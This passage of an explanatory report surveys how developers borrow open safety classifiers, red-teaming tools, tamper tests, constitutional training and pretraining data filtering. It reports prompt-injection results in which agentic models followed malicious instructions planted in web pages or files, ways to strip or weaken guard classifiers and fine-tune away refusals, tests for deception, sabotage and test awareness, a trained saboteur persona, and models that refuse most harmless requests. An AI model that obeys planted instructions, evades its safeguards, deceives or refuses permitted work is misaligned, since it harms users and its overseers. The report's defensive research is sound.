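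The reasoning can also contain invented material, including rules that are not in the deployer's policy, so it is not a reliable record of why the model reached its verdict. In one test, user messages tried to make the model say a phrase that its system instructions had forbidden. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the chat model it came from. OpenAI considers this weakness less important because it does not intend the safeguard models to chat with users. It may matter more than OpenAI suggests, because a classifier still has to read what users write, and some users will try to fool it.

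Companies much smaller than OpenAI also make classifiers of this kind. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced an open-weight model that can answer many policy questions in one pass. Zentropi had released its first CoPE model almost two years earlier, before gpt-oss-safeguard came out. In October 2026, the company Musubi contributed a policy-reading classifier with only 1.7 billion parameters to a collection run by ROOST, a non-profit that had helped OpenAI prepare gpt-oss-safeguard for release. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes Musubi's classifier as fast enough for live chat.

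### Renting a classifier from a cloud host

Developers reuse released classifiers in four main ways, and the simplest is to pay someone else to run one unchanged. Cloudflare offers the main Llama Guard 3 model, as *llama-guard-3-8b*, at $0.484 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million output tokens. At 500 tokens per check, including the form, a million checks would cost about $242.

A customer can use the classifier with a few lines of code and no machine-learning staff. One sample program on Cloudflare's page sends the classifier a harmless question about programming style and prints the result. The program does not block anything, so a customer who copied it would still need code to filter content based on the result.

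### Compressing a classifier for small devices

Developers can also shrink a classifier until it fits on a phone, where it can check messages without sending them to a server. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes how Meta reduced a 2.8-gigabyte model to 440 megabytes.

They removed a quarter of the model's layers, choosing the ones that seemed to contribute least, and narrowed those that remained. They then stored most of the model's numbers in 4 bits each instead of 16. A Llama model can produce about 128,000 different tokens, but Llama Guard needs only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few layout marks. Removing the part of the model that scores the other tokens saved about 131 megabytes.

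To recover performance lost in compression, the researchers trained the small model to match the probabilities that a larger Llama Guard gives, which raised its F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary training. In English it scored 0.904, against 0.899 for the uncompressed small model and 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Scores fell in some other languages, including French, where F1 dropped from 0.939 to 0.873. On a Motorola phone, the compressed model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds, which would be a noticeable delay if the app held back every message until the verdict arrived.

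In this case the lab that released the classifier also compressed it, which saved borrowers the work, but outsiders compress classifiers too. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B MLX 6bit*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a user's compressed copy of Mistral's classifier for Apple computers. The copy leaves out image moderation. According to the page, compression can shift borderline decisions, and users should test the copy on their own data. A company that downloads a compressed copy may therefore get different decisions from the ones the original developer tested.

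### Training a new classifier

Developers with more skill can train a released model further. Inan and colleagues trained both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on the ToxicChat data. Llama Guard needed only 20 percent of the data to do about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. This could save a small developer that pays people to label examples most of its labeling costs.

According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview*, the company built its own classifier from the Llama 3.1 chat model with 8 billion parameters rather than from Llama Guard. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With NVIDIA's settings, the additional weights come to about 3.4 million, less than 0.05 percent of the model.

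The classifier has 23 categories and covers nine languages. NVIDIA trained it on an earlier dataset of its own, translations of that dataset, and synthetic examples that Mistral's Mixtral models generated and Alibaba's Qwen3 labelled. In total, NVIDIA used models from three other companies to develop the classifier.

NVIDIA's classifier seems to have borrowed from Meta's Llama Guard. Its prompt template opens with almost the same sentence, uses the same markers around the list of categories and has several categories with nearly identical names. A search for models fine-tuned from Llama Guard's weights would miss this kind of reuse.

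### Using a classifier to train another model

A classifier can also help change the chat model itself. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) released Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters that cover 119 languages and dialects. One variant checks an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it, so software can stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

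Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies would forbid and others allow. To create examples, the researchers trained a strict classifier and a loose one and gave the label to content that the two classified differently. A deployer can treat controversial content as safe or unsafe, depending on how cautious it wants to be.

The researchers then used Qwen3Guard to train a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, through reinforcement learning. The chat model wrote answers, Qwen3Guard scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, an answer scored 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both it and the reasoning before it to be safe, and 0 otherwise. After this training, an independent classifier, WildGuard, judged 100 percent of the model's answers safe, up from 64.7 percent, but the model was nearly useless because it refused 96.6 percent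 of requests, up from 12.9 percent.

For the version that became Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the researchers added a score W for helpfulness, which came from another model. The reward was

- min(−10, W) if Qwen3Guard found the answer or the reasoning unsafe
- min(−5, W) if the answer was a refusal
- W in all other cases

An unsafe answer could never score above −10, however helpful it was, and a refusal could never score above −5. A safe and helpful answer therefore usually scored best, but a refusal scored better than an unsafe answer. After the model was trained with this reward, WildGuard classified 98.1 percent of its answers as safe, and its refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent. Since 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful, the model had presumably learned to give harmless answers to many of them.

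The size of the improvement depends on the judge. A large Qwen model rated 86.5 percent of the answers safe, well below WildGuard's figure but far above the 47.5 percent it gave the original model. The improved model also lost some ability. When it reasoned before answering, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 55.9 to 51.2 percent.

Qwen reused its own classifier in this experiment, not another developer's. But Qwen3Guard's weights are public, so a smaller developer could try the same method if it can afford to train a model with 4 billion parameters.

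### Whether Shieldstral builds on earlier classifiers

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced Shieldstral, a classifier with 3 billion parameters, on 4 August 2026. The user writes each policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor. Shieldstral computes a score between 0 and 1 by comparing how likely "yes" and "no" are as the next token. It does not write out its reasoning, so it takes much less compute to run than gpt-oss-safeguard. However, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends asking about one policy at a time, so a deployer that wants separate verdicts on ten policies has to run the classifier ten times.

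Mistral built Shieldstral from its own general-purpose model, Ministral-3B, rather than from an earlier classifier (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026, *Shieldstral*). Of about 54.1 million training examples, 45.2 million came from open-source text datasets. Mistral also generated 4.4 million text examples, using a taxonomy of 73 categories that it derived from 11 existing taxonomies. The categories include "Indiscriminate Weapons", an MLCommons hazard, and "Code Interpreter Abuse", which Meta had added to the MLCommons list for Llama Guard. Mistral does not name the datasets, so readers cannot tell how much of the labelling came from frontier labs.

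The researchers also measured how much the public data helped. On a set of detailed policy questions, Ministral-3B had an F1 of zero before safety training because it never flagged anything. Training on public data raised its F1 to 61.1 percent, adding Mistral's generated examples raised it to 84.4 percent, and combining several trained versions of the model raised it to 88.7 percent. Much of the improvement came from other people's data, though Mistral did a lot of work to clean it and convert it to one format.

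In Mistral's tests, Shieldstral matched the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on text, with an average F1 of 84.9 percent for both. On a test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral scored 91.3 percent and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1. Mistral built that test much as it had generated training examples for Shieldstral, which may have favoured its classifier somewhat, although the test used different categories and different models to write the examples. Even so, Mistral had published little safety work in 2025, and a year later it had made a competitive classifier, largely from public materials, and released the weights.

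### Why a released classifier is easy to remove

An open-weight chat model can run without the classifier that its developer releases alongside it. Fedorov and colleagues point out that a guard model need not share weights or even an architecture with the model it guards. The two are connected only by code in the deployer's software, which sends messages to the classifier and acts on its output. Anyone who controls that software can delete the code, and the chat model will work as before but slightly faster.

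With a closed model, the filter runs on the lab's servers. Customers can try to trick it, but they cannot turn it off. Once a lab releases the weights, whoever runs the model also controls the filter. OpenAI acknowledges this for gpt-oss-safeguard, writing that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. A cloud host can filter everything its customers send, but a customer who objects can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

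Most companies that drop a filter probably do so for ordinary reasons, such as cost, delays or complaints about false alarms. A company can also keep Llama Guard installed but get much less protection from it, by raising the threshold to 0.99 or checking only the first message of each conversation.

Deployers have good reason to keep a safety classifier on when the danger comes from their customers, but an attacker who runs the model privately will leave it out.

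Training safety into the chat model, as Qwen did with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, makes the protection a little harder to remove because there is no separate file to leave out. An attacker has to fine-tune the model, which takes some computing power and skill, or find prompts that get around the training. Fine-tuning can also weaken the protection by accident, so a company that adapts such a model to its own business may still need a classifier to check the model's outputs.

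## Red-teaming and evaluation methods: what can be copied and what cannot

Even after installing a classifier, a company has to attack its own chatbot, or get someone else to do it, to learn how the chatbot behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Labs have published a lot of material for this testing that companies can download, but people still have to do much of the work.

### The parts of a red-teaming exercise

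Suppose a small firm has built a chatbot for a chain of pharmacies. The firm starts with a list of harms, which might include dangerous advice about doses and leaks of customers' prescriptions. It writes test prompts for each harm, sends them to the chatbot and follows up where an answer suggests a weakness. Somebody then grades the answers. If some are bad, the firm needs a fix, such as a clearer instruction, a filter or more training. It then retests with the old prompts and some new ones, and adds ordinary questions to check that the chatbot hasn't become less useful by refusing to discuss doses at all.

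The firm could take most of its harm list from MLCommons and add harms specific to pharmacies. Grading is harder to copy. If a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, a good answer could prevent a poisoning. A grader without medical training might mark that answer as harmful, or pass one that gives the wrong amount.

Labs began sharing test prompts early. The Anthropic data from 2022 that Meta used for Llama Guard came from people trying to provoke harmful answers, and developers still test models on Anthropic's data from that period. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi that scored 0.95 out of 1 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection but only 0.56 on HarmBench, a newer public set of harmful requests. A developer's results therefore depend a good deal on which prompts it borrows.

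### Garak, PyRIT and Petri

More recent tools also automate the attempts and some of the grading. NVIDIA's Garak is a free scanner that sends a model many ready-made prompts and runs detectors over the answers. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* presents it as a way to check a model before release for data leaks, jailbreaks (ways around its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the model reads). In May 2026, Cankurt's *Garak* counted more than 50 groups of probes and 28 types of detector in the tool.

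Microsoft's PyRIT is designed more for people who already do red teaming. It automates their attacks, keeps a record of earlier exchanges and connects to a company's own system as well as to common models. The pharmacy firm would need to connect its own system because it wants to test its chatbot with all its instructions and filters in place. Microsoft has also released RAMPART, which turns past findings into tests that run again as the software changes.

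Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests models for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The user chooses a scenario, an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. In one scenario, the tested model receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

The first version of Petri had 111 scenarios, and Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional". Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more in January. With the third version, Anthropic let users modify the auditor and the tested model separately, and added a component that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. It also handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies would see the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on 8 May in *Anthropic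 hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. AISI has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. But outsiders do not get everything Anthropic has, since version 2.0 is a smaller version of Anthropic's internal audit, according to *Petri*, a page of third-party notes on the tool.

Running Petri costs money. Anthropic tested each model on all 181 scenarios with two auditor models, which produced 362 conversations per model. Three judge models then scored each conversation, for a total of 1,086 scores per model tested. A firm that copied this set-up would have to pay for four frontier models from three companies.

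Running these evaluations also takes judgement. Models sometimes realise they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios to be more realistic and added a classifier to catch implausible behaviour by the auditor. Among Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3 percent. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become so subtle that some models missed them. A developer who borrowed the method and looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models had become safer.

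Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios. The pharmacy firm could use Petri's scores to choose between two models, but not to show that either was safe enough.

| Part | What a developer can copy | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harm list | MLCommons hazards | Harms specific to its product and country |
| Test prompts | Public datasets, Petri's scenarios | Prompts in its users' languages and about its own tools |
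| Attempts | Garak, PyRIT, Petri's auditor | Computing power, and people who notice new weaknesses |
| Grading | Garak's detectors, Petri's judge | Experts for specialised answers, and someone to read transcripts |
| Fixes | Classifiers and training recipes | Staff, and a willingness to delay a release |
| Retest | RAMPART, or the same tests again | New prompts that played no part in the fix |

Developers that can afford specialists still hire them. Reflection, an open-weight start-up, advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff* to design and run its tests of biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking capabilities.

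### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can do all of this well and still not know what its open-weight model could do after someone trains away its refusals, which is what a tamper test measures.

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not train such a model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

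The researchers compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already rated o3 below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

Removing gpt-oss's refusals was easy and did little harm to its general abilities. After the biology training, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. The hacking training had very little effect. The model still performed worse than o3, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace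 and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open-weight models, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

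OpenAI hoped other developers would use its approach to tamper-testing gpt-oss, but it published only an outline. It withheld the altered models and the details of the training because these could also help attackers. Other developers therefore get the idea, the choice of comparisons and a description of the tests, and have to build the rest. To alter the models, OpenAI used the training system behind its own reasoning models. For one new biology test, it had PhD-level experts write up more than 100 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, kept 52, and had 12 experts answer questions about them to provide a human benchmark. Very few small developers could do the same. Of the models whose documentation *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined, only gpt-oss came with a tamper test.

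### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines, the American company led by Mira Murati, borrowed OpenAI's idea within a year. It released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and its full-precision version needs at least eight NVIDIA B300 processors to run, so the company is small only compared with the frontier labs.

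Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing, including the company's own, which had three tracks. The first tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including tasks involving tool use. The third used text, images and audio in 17 languages and paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, so that a model could not do well by refusing everything. On every track, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

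Four outside organisations also tested the models before release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for how its models should behave.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
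- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being in a test.

Thinking Machines says it found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where it tested safeguards, it says it did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

For the tamper test, Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its dangerous-capability tests on them. Their capabilities remained comparable to those of existing open-weight models. The company describes no extra training in biology or hacking, which was the more demanding half of OpenAI's test. This omission may not matter much, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their model's improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. Still, someone who trained Inkling specifically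 for biology could presumably make it more capable in that area than the version tested.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It credits OpenAI for the framework behind the tamper test, and also credits the four testers and several groups that work on filtering training data.

The company gives no scores for these tests. The safety scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) come from two public test sets, StrongREJECT and FORTRESS. Inkling scored 78.0 percent on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, the best of the six open-weight models in the comparison, and 95.9 percent on its harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0 percent on the adversarial prompts but only 55.1 percent on the harmless ones, which suggests it refused far too many harmless requests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small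 Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model scored 71.6 percent on the adversarial prompts.

A developer that borrowed only StrongREJECT would have learned almost nothing about how the nine models in Inkling's comparison differ, because they all scored between 98.0 and 99.8 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Inkling at 98.6 percent, but scored only 36.0 percent on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts.

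Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarked that Thinking Machines' model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form for developers to report who did the red teaming, how many people took part and whether the developer acted on the main findings. Thinking Machines names the organisations but does not give the number of testers or explain which fixes it made before release.

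Thinking Machines discloses that Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or worded indirectly. It recommends that deployers add a filter such as Llama Guard, which leaves part of the fix to them.

### K2-Horizon and A.X K2

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which also made K2-Think, published far more of its results than Thinking Machines did, though its tests covered less. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models that the institute released with their weights, training data and code. To test them as chatbots, the K2 team used 88 tasks from 65 published datasets, many of which it names. The flagship model scored 0.976 on refusing plainly harmful requests, but 0.760 on a part of Meta's CyberSec Eval that asks for help with cyberattacks. It also refused about half of the harmless prompts in two sets designed to look suspicious.

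A single average would have hidden much of this. *K2-V2* (2025) reported safety rates above 95 percent in most categories for the team's previous flagship model. In the new tests, the previous and new flagships both averaged 0.901, but the previous one was better at resisting jailbreaks (0.967 against 0.918) and much worse at answering harmless requests (0.637 against 0.800). Which model is safer to deploy depends on who will be using it.

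The team wrote some of its own tests because the borrowed ones did not cover local risks. One used harmful requests about government bodies, public figures and infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates. K2-Horizon scored 0.995 on it, against 0.960 for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team thinks the other models failed to recognise some requests as harmful without the regional context.

The worst results came from 311 tasks, adapted from five public benchmarks, in which the model could use a browser, run code or change files. In 40 of these tasks, the user's request was innocent but a web page, file or tool output contained malicious instructions. The model fully refused to follow them in only one task, and in 25 it gave usable help towards the harmful goal or took an unsafe action. The team advises against letting any of the six models work unattended.

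In these tests, the K2 team sent each prompt once and had no attacker who adapted to the model's answers, so it expects the scores to make the model look safer than it is. The team also left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and reports no tamper test. Readers can learn much more about K2-Horizon's weaknesses than about Inkling's, but Thinking Machines looked for more serious dangers in Inkling.

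The developers of the Korean model A.X K2 tested it with their own prompts, 224 attacks in Korean collected from staff annotators and an in-house red-teaming event (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). About 78 percent were conversations that built up to a harmful request over several messages. The attacks succeeded 12.1 percent of the time when the model answered directly, but 33.9 percent of the time when it reasoned first. Against Alibaba's Qwen3.5, they succeeded about 21 to 22 percent of the time in both modes, so A.X K2 was safer than Qwen3.5 only when it answered directly.

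Both teams left most of the grading to OpenAI's models. GPT-5 judged the Korean attacks. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 16,458 answers from each K2-Horizon model, nearly 99,000 in all, and the older GPT-4o judged most of the tasks involving tools. The K2 team had people review only the 20 tasks in which a user worked towards a harmful goal over several rounds. The team had the chat judge identify any harmful content in an answer before comparing the answer with the request, so that it would be less likely to mark a refusal as harmful because the question was alarming.

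"Free-riding" does not describe this borrowing very well, because OpenAI normally charges for access to these models. But the borrowing did let OpenAI's models largely determine what counted as a harmful answer in the work from Abu Dhabi and Korea.

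## Training recipes: constitutions and data filtering

Constitution-style training uses a model's judgements against written principles as training material. When a developer borrows a model only to grade test answers, the developer learns something about its own model without changing it.

### How constitution-style training works

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which Anthropic tested on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers started with a chat model trained only to be helpful, so it would usually go along with harmful requests.

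In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers' software then instructs the model to identify ways in which this answer is harmful or illegal. The model answers that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Another instruction tells the model to rewrite its answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk.

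Each principle in the constitution was a pair of such instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. There were 16 principles, many of them quite similar, and the software picked one at random for each round. The researchers put 182,831 harmful prompts through four rounds each, producing more than 700,000 revised answers. People wrote about a quarter of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a new model on the prompts and revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

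Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them according to a principle. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label recorded the second model's confidence in each answer, for example 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other. The researchers used these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. They then used those scores for reinforcement learning, much as Qwen later used scores from Qwen3Guard.

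The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were, so the method replaced human labels for harm but not for helpfulness. A small developer that copies it still needs a source of helpfulness, usually another company's chat model.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, which favoured the new models because the older ones often dodged. Too much training made the new models overly harsh or led them to add stock phrases, such as "valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers.

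Using more principles did not lower the harmfulness scores of the revised answers, though the researchers thought it made the answers more varied. *C3AI* (2025) similarly describes a method for choosing principles that cut a list of 58 to 15 and still produced an effective constitution. Writing the list is therefore a small part of the work, and a developer who borrows the procedure saves more effort by knowing that it works than by copying the list.

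### Replications on open models

Smaller groups have mostly replaced the reinforcement learning with a cheaper method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, so the developer doesn't need a preference model. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, DPO minimises

−ln σ( β · [ ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). The constant β sets how much a change in these probabilities affects the loss. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626.

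Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) applied the recipe to Mistral 7B, a model about a seventh the size of the one Anthropic used. The company took its harmful prompts and constitution from Anthropic, but wrote its own worked examples of critiques and revisions because Mistral 7B behaved too differently for Anthropic's examples to be useful. It treated each revised answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one, which removed the step of having a model compare two new answers. It used about 21,300 examples for fine-tuning and as many for DPO.

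The trained model avoided bad answers on all ten harmful prompts, while a comparison model trained without the constitutional data avoided them on five. When the researchers added a well-known jailbreak, the scores fell to five and one. The test was very small, and its prompts came from the same collection as the training data. The model also did just as well after fine-tuning alone, so the test doesn't show that the DPO stage helped.

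Hugging Face found no clear loss of helpfulness. On MT-Bench, a test in which a model rates conversations out of 10, adding some of the constitutional data raised the fine-tuned model's score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The company thought this was probably because Mistral's own chat model, which wrote the revisions, was already good. In March 2024 a user reported on GitHub that the released models did not reach the published MT-Bench scores, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

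Hugging Face turned the recipe into code, which made it much easier for other people to reuse. The blog post *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face* (2025) walks through it and recommends the company's training library to people with a single graphics processor.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, had more trouble with Llama 3-8B. Zhang generated about 11,000 revised conversations, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between pairs of new answers and trained the model on 5,000 of those choices with DPO. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent. The MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because of lower scores in the second turn of the conversations.

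The trained model also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers, which the model had learned to imitate. Zhang also suggested that only larger models can improve themselves in this way.

Model size alone is unlikely to explain the damage to Zhang's model, given Hugging Face's result with a slightly smaller one. Hugging Face mixed the revised answers with a large set of ordinary helpful conversations, as Anthropic had done. Zhang describes fine-tuning on the revised answers alone, after general instruction training. The lack of helpful examples may account for some of the damage, though the two projects also used different base models and data.

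*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later course project by Zhang, used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis and repeated sentences from answers before each stage of training. Zhang instructed it not to make any answer more or less willing to help. Training then ran smoothly, and by the end the model favoured the answer GPT-4o had chosen in 68 percent of pairs, up from 32 percent early in the run. But Zhang had not yet measured whether the finished model was safer, more helpful or less repetitive.

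*Multilingual Constitutional AI* extended the method to several languages and to culture-specific harms. The researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo and reported 50 percent more harmless outputs. They also built a dataset of 80,000 general examples in eight languages to mix with the safety data.

### Whether small models can criticise their own answers

The method depends on a model's ability to find faults in its own answers. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested this ability in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction from its internal activity. Then, without further training, they gave each model 90 harmful prompts and asked it to answer, criticise the answer and rewrite it.

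The answers of two Llama-based models were much less harmful after revision. The better model, which DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, eliminated harmful content in several categories. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved much less, mostly because their critiques did not identify the answers as harmful. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but added a warning instead of removing the harmful material.

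Part of the difference probably came from how the researchers prepared the models. After they suppressed Qwen's refusals, its score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, close to guessing, because it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. It could still identify harmful situations fairly well in multiple-choice questions. A developer who starts with Qwen's ordinary chat model might therefore get better critiques than this experiment suggests.

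Bai and colleagues found that even their largest model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but the revisions based on them were still generally less harmful. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse and large ones did about as well. Critiques therefore seem to help small models most, even though critiquing is the step those models do worst.

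Small developers often use a stronger model to help, as Zhang did with one from OpenAI. A frontier lab's model then makes some of the decisions, as it does with borrowed graders.

### Published constitutions and character training

Anthropic put the 2022 principles in a public code repository, and both Hugging Face and Zhang used them. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group should redevelop them and adapt them to where a model would be used.

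Some developers adapted the principles they borrowed. Hugging Face changed two so that its model would refuse harmful requests sarcastically, in the style of xAI's Grok. *Contextual Constitutional AI* tried adapting the principles to the context, again with a Mistral 7B model, because a randomly chosen principle may have nothing to do with the request. A principle about misogyny, for instance, is little help in revising advice on how to steal an iPhone.

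In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude under a Creative Commons CC0 dedication, which allows anyone to use it for any purpose without asking permission. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, so a developer can't simply paste it into the 2022 Constitutional AI procedure as a list of instructions. It is unclear how many other developers have trained models on it.

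A constitution can also describe a model's general character. Anthropic and OpenAI both train models for character, but neither has published its full procedure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, including one co-author from Anthropic, built an open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including humorous, loving and sarcastic ones. They then used the constitutions to train three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

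For each persona, the researchers gave the constitution to a larger teacher model, Z.ai's GLM 4.5 Air, and told it to answer prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. After that, they had the small model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on the results.

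To measure the effect, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to say which it had chosen. A judge model then guessed the trait from the answer. Repeating this 25,000 times produced a ranking of about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the rankings of the three models, each from a different company, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so they had come to behave quite similarly. The new character held up better against adversarial prompts than one set by instructions alone, and the models' scores on common benchmarks did not fall.

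One of the 11 personas was a saboteur that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice, and the recipe worked for it too. A borrowed training recipe therefore makes a model safer only if the person using it writes a decent constitution. Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and trained models, including the saboteur.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Constitution-style training leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place, and fine-tuning can often recover it. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. It removes the relevant material before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

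In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They used a Llama model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the training documents passed this check and needed no further review. A small classifier estimated how likely each of the others was to contain the unwanted material. Running the classifier took about 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

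The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To be cautious, they dropped every document the term search had caught from most of the training data. These documents made up 8.42 percent of the total, and many were harmless. One version used the classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the final stage of training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also made a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated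 subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while attackers can usually undo other defences within several hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text. This durability helps open-weight developers whose customers will adapt the model for ordinary purposes.

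O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. They think the harder part may be finding good training data, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering also has gaps that more computing power for the filter would not close:

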